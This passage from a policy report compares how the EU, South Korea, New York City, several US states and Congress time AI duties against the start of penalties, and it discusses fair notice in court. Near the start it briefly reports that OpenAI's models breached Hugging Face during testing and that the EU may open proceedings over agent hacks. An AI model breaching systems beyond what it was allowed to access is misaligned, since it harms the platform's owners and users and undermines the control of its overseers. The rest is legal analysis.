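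By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

Such a case could raise the unsettled question about the first year. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the breach happened before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission might avoid that question by focusing on later conduct, such as weak risk controls that continued after 2 August, a late incident report or a misleading reply to a request for information.

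The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply, rather than any objection about timing or standards. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that it covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A finished harmonised standard would not settle that dispute, because it would set out how to meet a duty, and the companies can argue that no duty applied.

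Even with the power to fine, the AI Office may also be unable to check the information providers give it. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

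### Bans with guidelines two days late

The EU had already used a shorter version of this sequence for the Act's bans on certain practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on them on 4 February, and the penalties took effect on 2 August. Using a banned system was illegal from the first day, but companies had almost six months to read the guidelines before anyone could fine them.

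The late guidelines did little harm where fines were concerned, but a company unsure whether its product was banned had to decide whether to withdraw it by 2 February without seeing them. According to the Commission's July 2026 announcement, enforcement of the bans was to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the penalties took effect. A likely reason for the delay is that countries were slow to set up national authorities, and the AI Office received its share of the enforcement work only on that August date.

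### Four months to mark AI-generated content

For AI-generated content, the EU delayed a duty rather than the fines, and only for systems already on the market. From 2 August 2026, providers must put machine-readable marks, such as watermarks or metadata, on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The Commission had proposed a six-month transition. The other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, had no transition.

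A voluntary code again took the place of a standard, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission's announcement still listed its guidelines as a draft days before the duty began. The final version followed, but a provider launching a new image generator in early August had to build its marking system largely from the code and the draft.

The extra time also depended on the launch date. A company that released an image generator on 1 August could sell it without marks until 2 December, while a competitor that released one on 3 August needed them immediately. This is the same kind of unequal treatment as in the high-risk rules, but it lasted only four months.

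## South Korea and New York City: regulators who held back enforcement of AI laws

EU legislators wrote the late dates into law, as they did when they postponed the high-risk rules. In South Korea and New York City, the legislatures each set a single start date and the duties took effect on time, but regulators had already announced that they would hold off on enforcement. Both laws matter to our forty-person company because South Korea regulates hiring software and New York City regulates the employers who use it.

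| | South Korea | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Duty date | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2023 |
| Standard date | 21 and 22 January 2026 (guidelines and decree) | 6 April 2023 (city rule) |
| Penalty date | 22 January 2027 at the earliest, except after serious harm | 5 July 2023 |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $500 for a first breach, up to $1,500 for each later one |

### A decree that arrived with the law

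South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and gave companies until 22 January 2026 to prepare. The Act left much of the detail to an enforcement decree, which is a binding regulation, and to guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did not do so until 8 September, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Formal consultation on a revised draft ran from 12 November to 22 December, leaving a month to finish the text. The decree took effect on the same day as the Act. The ministry published its guideline on how to comply one day earlier, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site.

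Drafts of the guidelines had been public since September, but when the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI startups in December 2025, 98% said they did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. The government kept the start date but promised a grace period.

The decree settled some questions well. For instance, it limits the Act's extra safety duties for the largest AI systems to those that took 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations to train, use the most advanced technology, and can affect people's fundamental rights on a large scale. The training threshold, at least, leaves little room for dispute.

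The definition of "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, is less clear. The Act lists ten areas, including hiring, loan screening and healthcare, and under the decree the severity of the risk also matters. Digital Today reported that the ministry excludes cases in which a person takes part in the final decision, because it considers them controllable. The strictest duties may therefore not apply to the ranking company's software if a recruiter looks at its list and then chooses whom to interview.

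A company that can't tell whether the duties apply to it may ask the ministry. MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, announced in November 2025, gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with one possible extension of another 30. On those terms, a company that asked on the day the Act took effect would have had an answer by late March 2026. The answer is a useful substitute for a standard on whether the duties apply, but it does not cover how to meet them.

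The draft mainly specified paperwork for meeting the high-impact duties. A high-impact operator must post the main points of its risk management plan on its website, name the person who supervises the system and keep its records for five years. The ranking company could do all of that without learning how large an age gap is tolerable. The draft also offered some companies a defence resembling the EU's presumption of conformity. A company that had already taken equivalent steps under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, would count as having met those duties.

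### What the ministry held back

The ministry said it would not fine or investigate companies for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The pause on investigations matters more than the pause on fines because of how the Act's sanctions work.

According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, companies can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. Foreign companies can also be fined for failing to appoint a required local representative. If a company fails to label AI-generated content or neglects its duties for high-impact AI, the sanction is a corrective order. Companies can also be fined for disobeying such an order, according to Cooley, an American law firm.

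The Act therefore already addresses much of the fair-notice complaint. If the ranking company misjudged what its risk management plan should contain, the ministry would have to tell it what to change, and could fine it only if it refused. Companies would already get a warning about the duties they find hardest to interpret, so a pause on fines alone would have changed little for those duties. But the ministry also paused investigations, giving up its usual means of finding breaches and writing orders to correct them.

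The fines are also small, which weakens the case for a pause. A fine of thirty million won would hurt a firm of forty people but probably wouldn't bankrupt it, and it would matter little to a large company. Cooley notes that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost far more than the fine.

The deferral seems to rest only on enforcement discretion. The ministry announced it in press releases, and its outline of the draft decree does not list a grace period among the provisions. One article in the outline lets the ministry skip investigations, but only when it already has enough evidence or when someone complains for an improper purpose, so the article would not cover a general deferral in the law's first year.

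The ministry could therefore end the deferral as easily as it began it. A company that told its users nothing about its AI in 2026 was breaking the law, even though the ministry was not issuing fines. The ministry's promise covers only the deferral period, which leaves open whether a breach from March 2026 could lead to a fine in 2027. A fine seems unlikely if the company has since fixed the problem, because the ministry presents the year as a time for guidance.

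### A moratorium in effect

The ministry was fairly frank about the purpose. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes its official documents on the September 2025 draft as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". (Min, a privacy lawyer, was writing before the ministry settled on a minimum of one year and described the grace period as lasting several.)

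The exception for serious harm left some enforcement in place during the first year. But it works only after the harm has happened, and best when the harm makes the news. The ministry would hear about a death linked to a medical AI system. Age discrimination in hiring might well count as a human rights violation, but the ministry would be much less likely to hear about it. If a few hundred older applicants never got an interview, nobody would compare their results with those of younger applicants without an investigation.

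Min also criticizes the decree for narrowing the law while the grace period delayed it. The ministry could have added new areas to the high-impact list but chose not to. The decree's computing threshold is ten times the one the EU uses for its strictest model rules. The decree also exempts companies that deploy someone else's AI from their duties once the developer has met its own. Min concludes that meaningful oversight will have to come from the data protection law, which has a stronger regulator.

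Lee reports similar objections from civil society groups, who say the Act has few consequences for companies and does little for people harmed by AI. South Korea's human rights commission objected instead to the decree's vague wording, which it said would probably create gaps and loopholes. That is a reason to write clearer rules, which companies were also asking for.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was more positive. In October 2026 it called South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the Act's first year a useful reference for other countries, as 심 reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (2026). AWS sells AI services to companies that the Act covers, so its approval is better evidence that the burden was light than that the law worked well.

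### Guidelines did not end the uncertainty

By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, as 조 reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties and 117 were about deciding whether a system is high-impact. The ministry had explained the transparency duties in some detail, so the number of companies they cover probably explains the volume of enquiries about them as much as any lack of clarity does. A total of 461 enquiries in eight months is not huge, although companies that expect no investigation have little reason to ask.

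Some of the confusion came from the guidelines. They let a company mark AI-generated content visibly or invisibly, for example in a file's metadata, but a company that marks it invisibly must also tell users at least once in words or speech. The Act doesn't distinguish between the two methods. One lawyer complained that it would be more efficient to put the marking duty on the developers of AI models, who have the technical means to add invisible marks, than on the companies that use the models.

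Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks the criteria for the high-impact test should be in a statute or binding regulation rather than in guidance. The test depends on whether a system has a "significant effect", which people can reasonably judge differently, and a company can't safely rely on a document that the ministry may revise at any time.

There is also a dispute about AI that companies use only internally. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business group, proposed 19 changes to the Act. The group objected that in-house AI faces the same rules as services for customers. Less than three weeks later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned a seminar in Seoul that the Act might not cover some in-house AI, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants could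 argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside the Act. It might then not tell applicants that it had used AI, and they would have no reason to challenge the result.

The two complaints depend on different readings of the word "provide". Ten months after the Act took effect, neither the decree nor the guidelines had settled which reading is right.

Kang also questioned how much the human decision-maker simplifies things. If a recruiter has seen the software's score, someone still has to work out how far it influenced the choice, and the ranking company still can't know how every customer uses its list. Kang did not think this excused companies from acting. Some were already considering a separate "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without meeting the legal definition of high-impact. This is one lawyer's account of companies' plans and doesn't measure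 compliance, but it suggests that the pause didn't stop all preparation.

Meanwhile, the law kept changing. An amended Act and decree took effect on 21 July 2026, partly to encourage public bodies to adopt AI, as the lawyer 이 noted in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). Lawmakers filed nine more amending bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. Another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees or manages them. Companies that want to wait until the rules stop changing may therefore wait a long time.

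### What happens after January 2027

The ministry has promised a deferral of "at least" one year, so it will end no earlier than 22 January 2027, but the promise sets no latest date. In July 2026 Lee treated an extension as undecided.

The ministry has started revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on the duties that follow, according to 서울신문's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), a newspaper report from September. It aims to publish the revised guidelines in January 2027, and by the end of June at the latest.

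If the deferral ends on 22 January and the revision slips to June, companies will face about five months of possible investigations under criteria that the ministry has already decided to rewrite. If the ministry extends the deferral until the revision is done, its own drafting speed will determine when penalties start. The ministry writes the guidelines, runs the investigations and sets the length of the pause, so only the National Assembly, by changing the law, has much power to speed it up.

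Lee recommends phased enforcement with higher fines instead of another extension. The ministry could, for example, start with the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which most companies can meet with a sentence on a screen. It could probably begin investigating high-impact systems fairly early, because a company that guessed wrong would first be ordered to fix the problem. Higher fines would need new legislation and would strengthen the fair-notice argument.

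### New York waits for a formula

New York City's regulator waited for something much more specific before enforcing Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tools.

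The law required the audit to test for unequal effects by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it did not say how to calculate them. It also applied only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, without defining "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing a binding rule to settle both points when the law took effect on 1 January 2023. The department had already postponed enforcement until 15 April, citing the number of public comments, and later moved the date again. It published the final rule on 6 April 2023 and started enforcement 90 days later, on 5 July.

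The rule's main calculation is simple. Suppose hiring software puts forward 50 of every 100 male applicants and 36 of every 100 female applicants. The auditor divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

This figure is the impact ratio for women. For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

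The rule sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes 0.72 has complied with Local Law 144, but it might still face a discrimination claim, because American discrimination law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city avoided defining "acceptable" bias by requiring employers to disclose the figure and leaving others to judge it. The audit does not cover age, so it would not reveal the fault that the ranking company already knows about.

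The rule was narrower than the law's wording might suggest. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A tool is not covered if a recruiter treats its ranking as one of several equal considerations. In practice, each employer decides whether its use of a tool is covered.

### Few audits after the rule existed

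By July 2023, employers had had three months to read the formula and definition, and the city could fine them. The fine could be $500 for a first breach and up to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate breach. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could in principle owe $149,000, several times the Korean maximum.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

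The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably use no such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on it heavily enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful, and the study's term for this is "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 9% if half of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 60% if only 30 did. The count of notices is even less reliable, because the rule lets employers send them by mail or email, where a student would not see them.

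Nearly all of the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools in use may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse ratios may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. A rejected applicant could use a bad ratio as evidence in court, so an employer could have a good reason not to publish one even if it understood the rule perfectly.

### The city found one problem and the auditors found seventeen

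An audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, comes closer to measuring breaches. It examined how the department had enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025.

An applicant who gets no notice cannot know that software ranked them, so employers that may be breaking the law by not giving notice are the least likely to attract a complaint. People who did want to complain also had difficulty. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, did not reach the right place.

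The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases, which they called "potential" because only the department can establish a breach. The 32 companies can't be taken to represent all the city's employers. But both reviews covered the same companies under the same rules, so the difference must come from how each side investigated or how it interpreted the rules.

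Two public bodies read the same rule and reached very different totals, which could support the view that the standard was still too vague. The auditors attributed the difference mostly to the quality of the city's checks. The department's staff lacked the technical knowledge to assess the tools and had not consulted the city's technology office.

Either way, the lack of a standard can't fully explain why few employers posted audits, since the city had published its rule, allowed time to adapt and gained the power to fine. Employers with doubts were unlikely to be checked, so they probably had the least to lose by saying nothing. South Korea's ministry could have the same trouble in 2027, because its high-impact category also depends partly on how far a person relies on the software, and the ministry will start with very little experience of investigating.

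New York provides less evidence about whether the six-month delay was wise. Nobody measured compliance in the first half of 2023, and no comparable city enforced the same law from the first day. The delay may have done no harm, given how little changed afterwards, or employers may have learned from it early on that they could ignore the law.

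## US state AI laws: recognised frameworks, cure periods and company-written standards

New York City's regulator held off enforcing the city's hiring law until it had written a rule. States that have passed broader AI laws mostly tried to avoid that wait by using substitutes for an official standard. Texas relies on warnings and on defences for companies that find their own mistakes. California and New York State require the largest AI developers to write the standards that the state will hold them to. Colorado started with a duty of reasonable care backed by existing frameworks, but its penalties now depend on rules that its attorney general must write.

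| State | Duty date | What explains the duty | Penalty date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | The statute, then a written notice to the company | 60 days after the notice |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general's rules, due by the same day | After the rules and a court ruling |
| California | 1 January 2026 | The developer's own published framework | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | The developer's own published framework, plus any state rules | 1 January 2027 |

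### Texas bans deliberate misuse

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The act places a few prohibitions on private companies, most of which depend on what the company intended. For example, nobody may deploy an AI system that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, or build one "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent.

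This removes most of the need for a technical standard. Our forty-person company knows that its ranking software passes over older applicants too often. In the EU it will have to work out how large a gap is acceptable, but in Texas the gap alone does not breach the Act, whatever its size. Employment discrimination law still applies. Someone who deliberately does something forbidden also can't easily complain of unfair surprise.

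The drawback is that the Act covers few of the harms that regulators elsewhere want standards to address. For example, a company that never checked how its software treats older people has probably not violated the Act.

### Sixty days to put things right

Only the attorney general can bring a case for breach of the Texas Act. An investigation can begin when a consumer complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general may then demand information from the company, including the metrics it uses to judge the system and the limitations it knows about. If the attorney general concludes that the company has broken the Act, the office must send the company a written notice naming the provisions involved.

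The company can then avoid a lawsuit if, within 60 days, it corrects the violation, sends a written statement with documents showing how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. If the notice went out on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could sue on 30 April at the earliest. A company that had done all this by 29 April would pay nothing, even if the violation had gone on for a year before the notice.

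A company that doesn't cure the violation faces these penalties:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One that the court finds curable, or a breach of the written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| One that the court finds uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| One that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

For a violation that continues for 100 days, the daily penalty alone comes to between $200,000 and $4 million, so the amount depends heavily on the court. The attorney general must give notice and wait 60 days even when the harm can't be undone, as when a chatbot has already encouraged someone to hurt themselves, and in such cases the wait only delays the lawsuit.

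A cure period is one of the best answers to the fair-notice objection. The company learns which provision the state thinks it has broken and gets time to respond before it can owe a penalty, much as South Korean companies get a corrective order before a fine. It is odd, though, to find one in a law about deliberate wrongdoing, since people who break a rule on purpose least need a warning.

The drawback of a cure period is that it weakens the incentive to comply before receiving a notice. Suppose that compliance costs $100,000 and that a company caught without it would have to comply and also pay a $200,000 fine. Without a cure period, being caught costs $300,000, so complying early is cheaper if the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. With a cure period, being caught costs only the $100,000 for compliance, so waiting is cheaper unless the company is certain to be caught. Real companies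 also comply because customers ask or because they want to obey the law, and some could not rebuild their software in 60 days. But the calculation suggests that a cure period needs a regulator who sends many notices.

California's general privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days after a notice to cure violations. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses his office had notified had come into compliance within the 30 days. The rest were still inside the period or under investigation. That is a good result, but it covers only the businesses the office had found, not any others that were waiting for a notice before complying.

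### What following a framework proves

The Texas Act also refers to work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in 2024. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes substantial compliance with the profile as a safe harbour in its own right.

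Under the statute, a defendant avoids liability if it discovers a violation through feedback from someone else, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to substantially comply with the NIST profile or another recognised framework.

This provision therefore protects a company that discovers a violation by testing, even if it has never read the NIST framework, but not one that follows the framework carefully and never notices the violation. The ranking company found its age gap through its own tests, so if the gap did amount to a violation, the company would not need to have followed NIST to be protected.

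The provision doesn't require the company to fix the violations it finds, or to find them before the attorney general does. A court may well read those conditions into it, because otherwise a company could test its product, learn that it breaks the law, keep selling it and be better protected than before the test.

Even a safe harbour that rewarded following the NIST framework would have a problem, because the framework describes a process and leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A company makes people responsible for AI risk, works out how customers will use the system, measures what could go wrong and decides what to do about it.

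Two makers of hiring software could follow the same recognised framework and set different limits. One might tolerate a gap of two percentage points between age groups, while the other tolerates ten and records its reasons. A safe harbour would protect both. Following the framework would show that they had asked the right questions, which is useful because a regulator can check the records, but it wouldn't show that either product was acceptable.

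Ohio in 2018 and Utah in 2021 passed laws that applied the idea to cybersecurity. A company that keeps a written security programme in line with a recognised framework has a defence when people sue it over a data breach. Utah withholds the defence from a company that knew of the threat that caused the breach and did not act within a reasonable time. The Texas text has no condition of this kind.

Little evidence shows whether these laws improved security. Companies don't have to register to use the defence, so its use becomes visible only when a company suffers a breach, gets sued and stays in court long enough to raise it. Safe harbours also suit cybersecurity better than AI, because several of the cybersecurity frameworks list specific controls, such as encrypting stored data, that an outside expert can look for, and AI has few equivalents so far.

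### Colorado ties penalties to the attorney general's rules

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to the EU's approach. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If a company took the steps listed in the Act and any added by the attorney general's rules, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

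Companies using high-risk AI had to run a risk management programme, and the state would judge whether it was reasonable partly by reference to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission had found unsuitable for the AI Act. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks. The Texas provision did not require the fix.

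None of this took effect. The legislature first moved the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws.

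The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to pause the case. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that, according to their joint motion, he did not intend to enforce the Act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished writing rules. A magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and the state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides on that request.

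The legislature then replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must complete the rules by the same date, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The rules must explain the term "materially influence", as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes, so Colorado faces the same difficulty as New York City did in deciding how large a part software must play in a decision.

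LawFuel reads the court's pause as covering the new Act too. If so, the attorney general could adopt the rules on 1 January 2027, and xAI could file its request for an injunction by 29 January. If the court then refused the injunction on 30 April, the state could fine violations from 15 May, four and a half months after the duty began. If the rules slipped to June, the penalty date would slip too, but the duty date would not. If the court granted the injunction, there might be no penalties.

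The pause also protects companies from penalties and investigation for violations up to the end of the 14 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The EU, by contrast, left open whether companies could later be penalised for violations during the first year of its duties on general-purpose models.

Of the AI laws discussed so far, Colorado's therefore has the clearest link between penalties and published rules, but that link comes from an agreement between the parties to a lawsuit. The judge approved the agreement but did not hold that a state must publish rules before it fines anyone.

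The new Act also gives companies a 60-day cure period, a provision that expires three years after the Act takes effect. A temporary cure period makes more sense than a permanent one because honest mistakes are most common when a law is new. Once the provision expires, a company can no longer plan to put off complying until its first notice.

This leniency harms the people the software judges. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that the Act exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and that individuals can't sue under it. If the ranking company's software wrongly rejects an applicant in February 2027, the state probably can't act for her either.

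### Companies that write their own standard

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the ranking company has no duties under it. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

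Company-written standards answer the objection that companies lack notice, because a company can hardly claim not to have known what the law required when it wrote the requirement itself. The state did not need to wait for a standards body, so penalties could begin on the same day as the duties. A company can also update its framework for new technology much faster than a committee could revise a standard.

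The weakness of company-written standards is that the company chooses how much to promise. One developer might write that it will not release a model that correctly answers more than a fifth of a set of questions about making biological weapons. Another might write that senior staff will consider the results of safety tests before each release. If both then release models that correctly answer a third of the questions, the first has broken its framework and may owe $1 million. The second has complied as long as senior staff considered the test results. Only the company that made the stricter promise risks a penalty, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

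The Act slightly limits companies' freedom to write their own standards. A framework must cover listed topics, including the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, so a developer can't leave the subject out. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it difficult to weaken the framework unnoticed, though the company may still do so openly because the state doesn't approve the text. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for similar frameworks, but regulators there first endorsed a common list of commitments.

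Legislators also softened the bill before it passed. The *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a committee of the state assembly, records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments excused false statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally with a confidential summary to the state's emergency services office. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules.

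New York reached a similar design after a dispute about vagueness. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, in the words of Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

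New York's AI safety law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final text also drops the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors. Without auditors, the state will depend largely on companies' own reports of whether they have kept their promises.

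Unlike California, New York has a new office, in its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The developers pay for the office, which should help it avoid the staff shortages that trouble the EU's AI Office. The department may adopt rules "as needed", so penalties don't wait for them, and it can tighten the law later if the companies' frameworks turn out to be empty. MultiState notes that the Act specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements. Such rules would give the public more information about a model without limiting how dangerous it may be.

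### Proposals in Congress

Some campaigners want the federal government to reject company-written standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with mandatory independent audits. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. If they are right, that undermines the California approach, because even a precisely worded company standard does little if nobody can check whether the company follows it.

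The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is similar to the state laws. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and tell a federal official about serious incidents. The penalty would be much larger than in the states, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that published a report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

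An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That ban could have put the California and New York laws on hold.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act was the Senate bill that came closest to a vote. On 29 September, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would set up an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and make companies share new models with the federal government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, written after an interview with Brian Schatz, one of the bill's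 backers). A company either shares a model or doesn't, so penalties for breaking that duty would not need to depend on a published standard.

A related bill that Warner introduced in July would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, at least 21 days before release. Those that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

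The text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers a model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. A developer could misjudge whether its model meets that definition, and a daily fine would add up quickly while it disputed the matter. California avoids most of this uncertainty by counting arithmetic operations, a cruder measure of danger but one that a company can check before it starts training.

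Senators from both parties also discussed a broader duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). "Reasonable steps" would raise the same difficulty as "acceptable" risk in the EU, although a company asked to explain itself would at least learn the regulator's concerns before any penalty. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

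## What courts require before a fine: rulings on notice

Legislators and regulators chose most of the delays described so far, though Colorado's came from a deal between the two sides of a lawsuit. A company without such a delay can still ask a court to cancel a fine on the grounds that the company lacked fair notice. In the United States, this argument rests on the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which restricts how the government may take someone's property. EU courts rely on the principle of legal certainty and, for penalties, on the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

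The main American rulings come from federal appeals courts, known as circuits. One circuit doesn't have to follow another, so a company's protection depends partly on which court hears its case.

### The EPA kept its rule and lost its fine

General Electric had a workshop in Chamblee, Georgia, that took old electrical transformers out of service. The transformers contained PCBs, toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules allowed the company to drain a transformer, rinse it with solvent and send it to a chemical landfill if it burned both the drained fluid and the dirty solvent.

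In March 1987 the company began to distil the dirty solvent first. About 90% boiled off and condensed as nearly pure solvent, which the company used to rinse more transformers. The other 10% contained almost all the PCBs, and the company burned it at once. The EPA decided that the rules required the company to burn all the solvent immediately. An EPA judge agreed and fined the company $25,000, but also found that distillation reduced the amount of contaminated material to get rid of. The agency's appeals board upheld the fine.

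In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the D.C. Circuit considered separately what the rule meant and whether the EPA could punish the company for misreading it. The court accepted the EPA's reading of the rule because American courts at that time accepted any plausible reading an agency gave its own regulations, even one that would surprise a careful reader.

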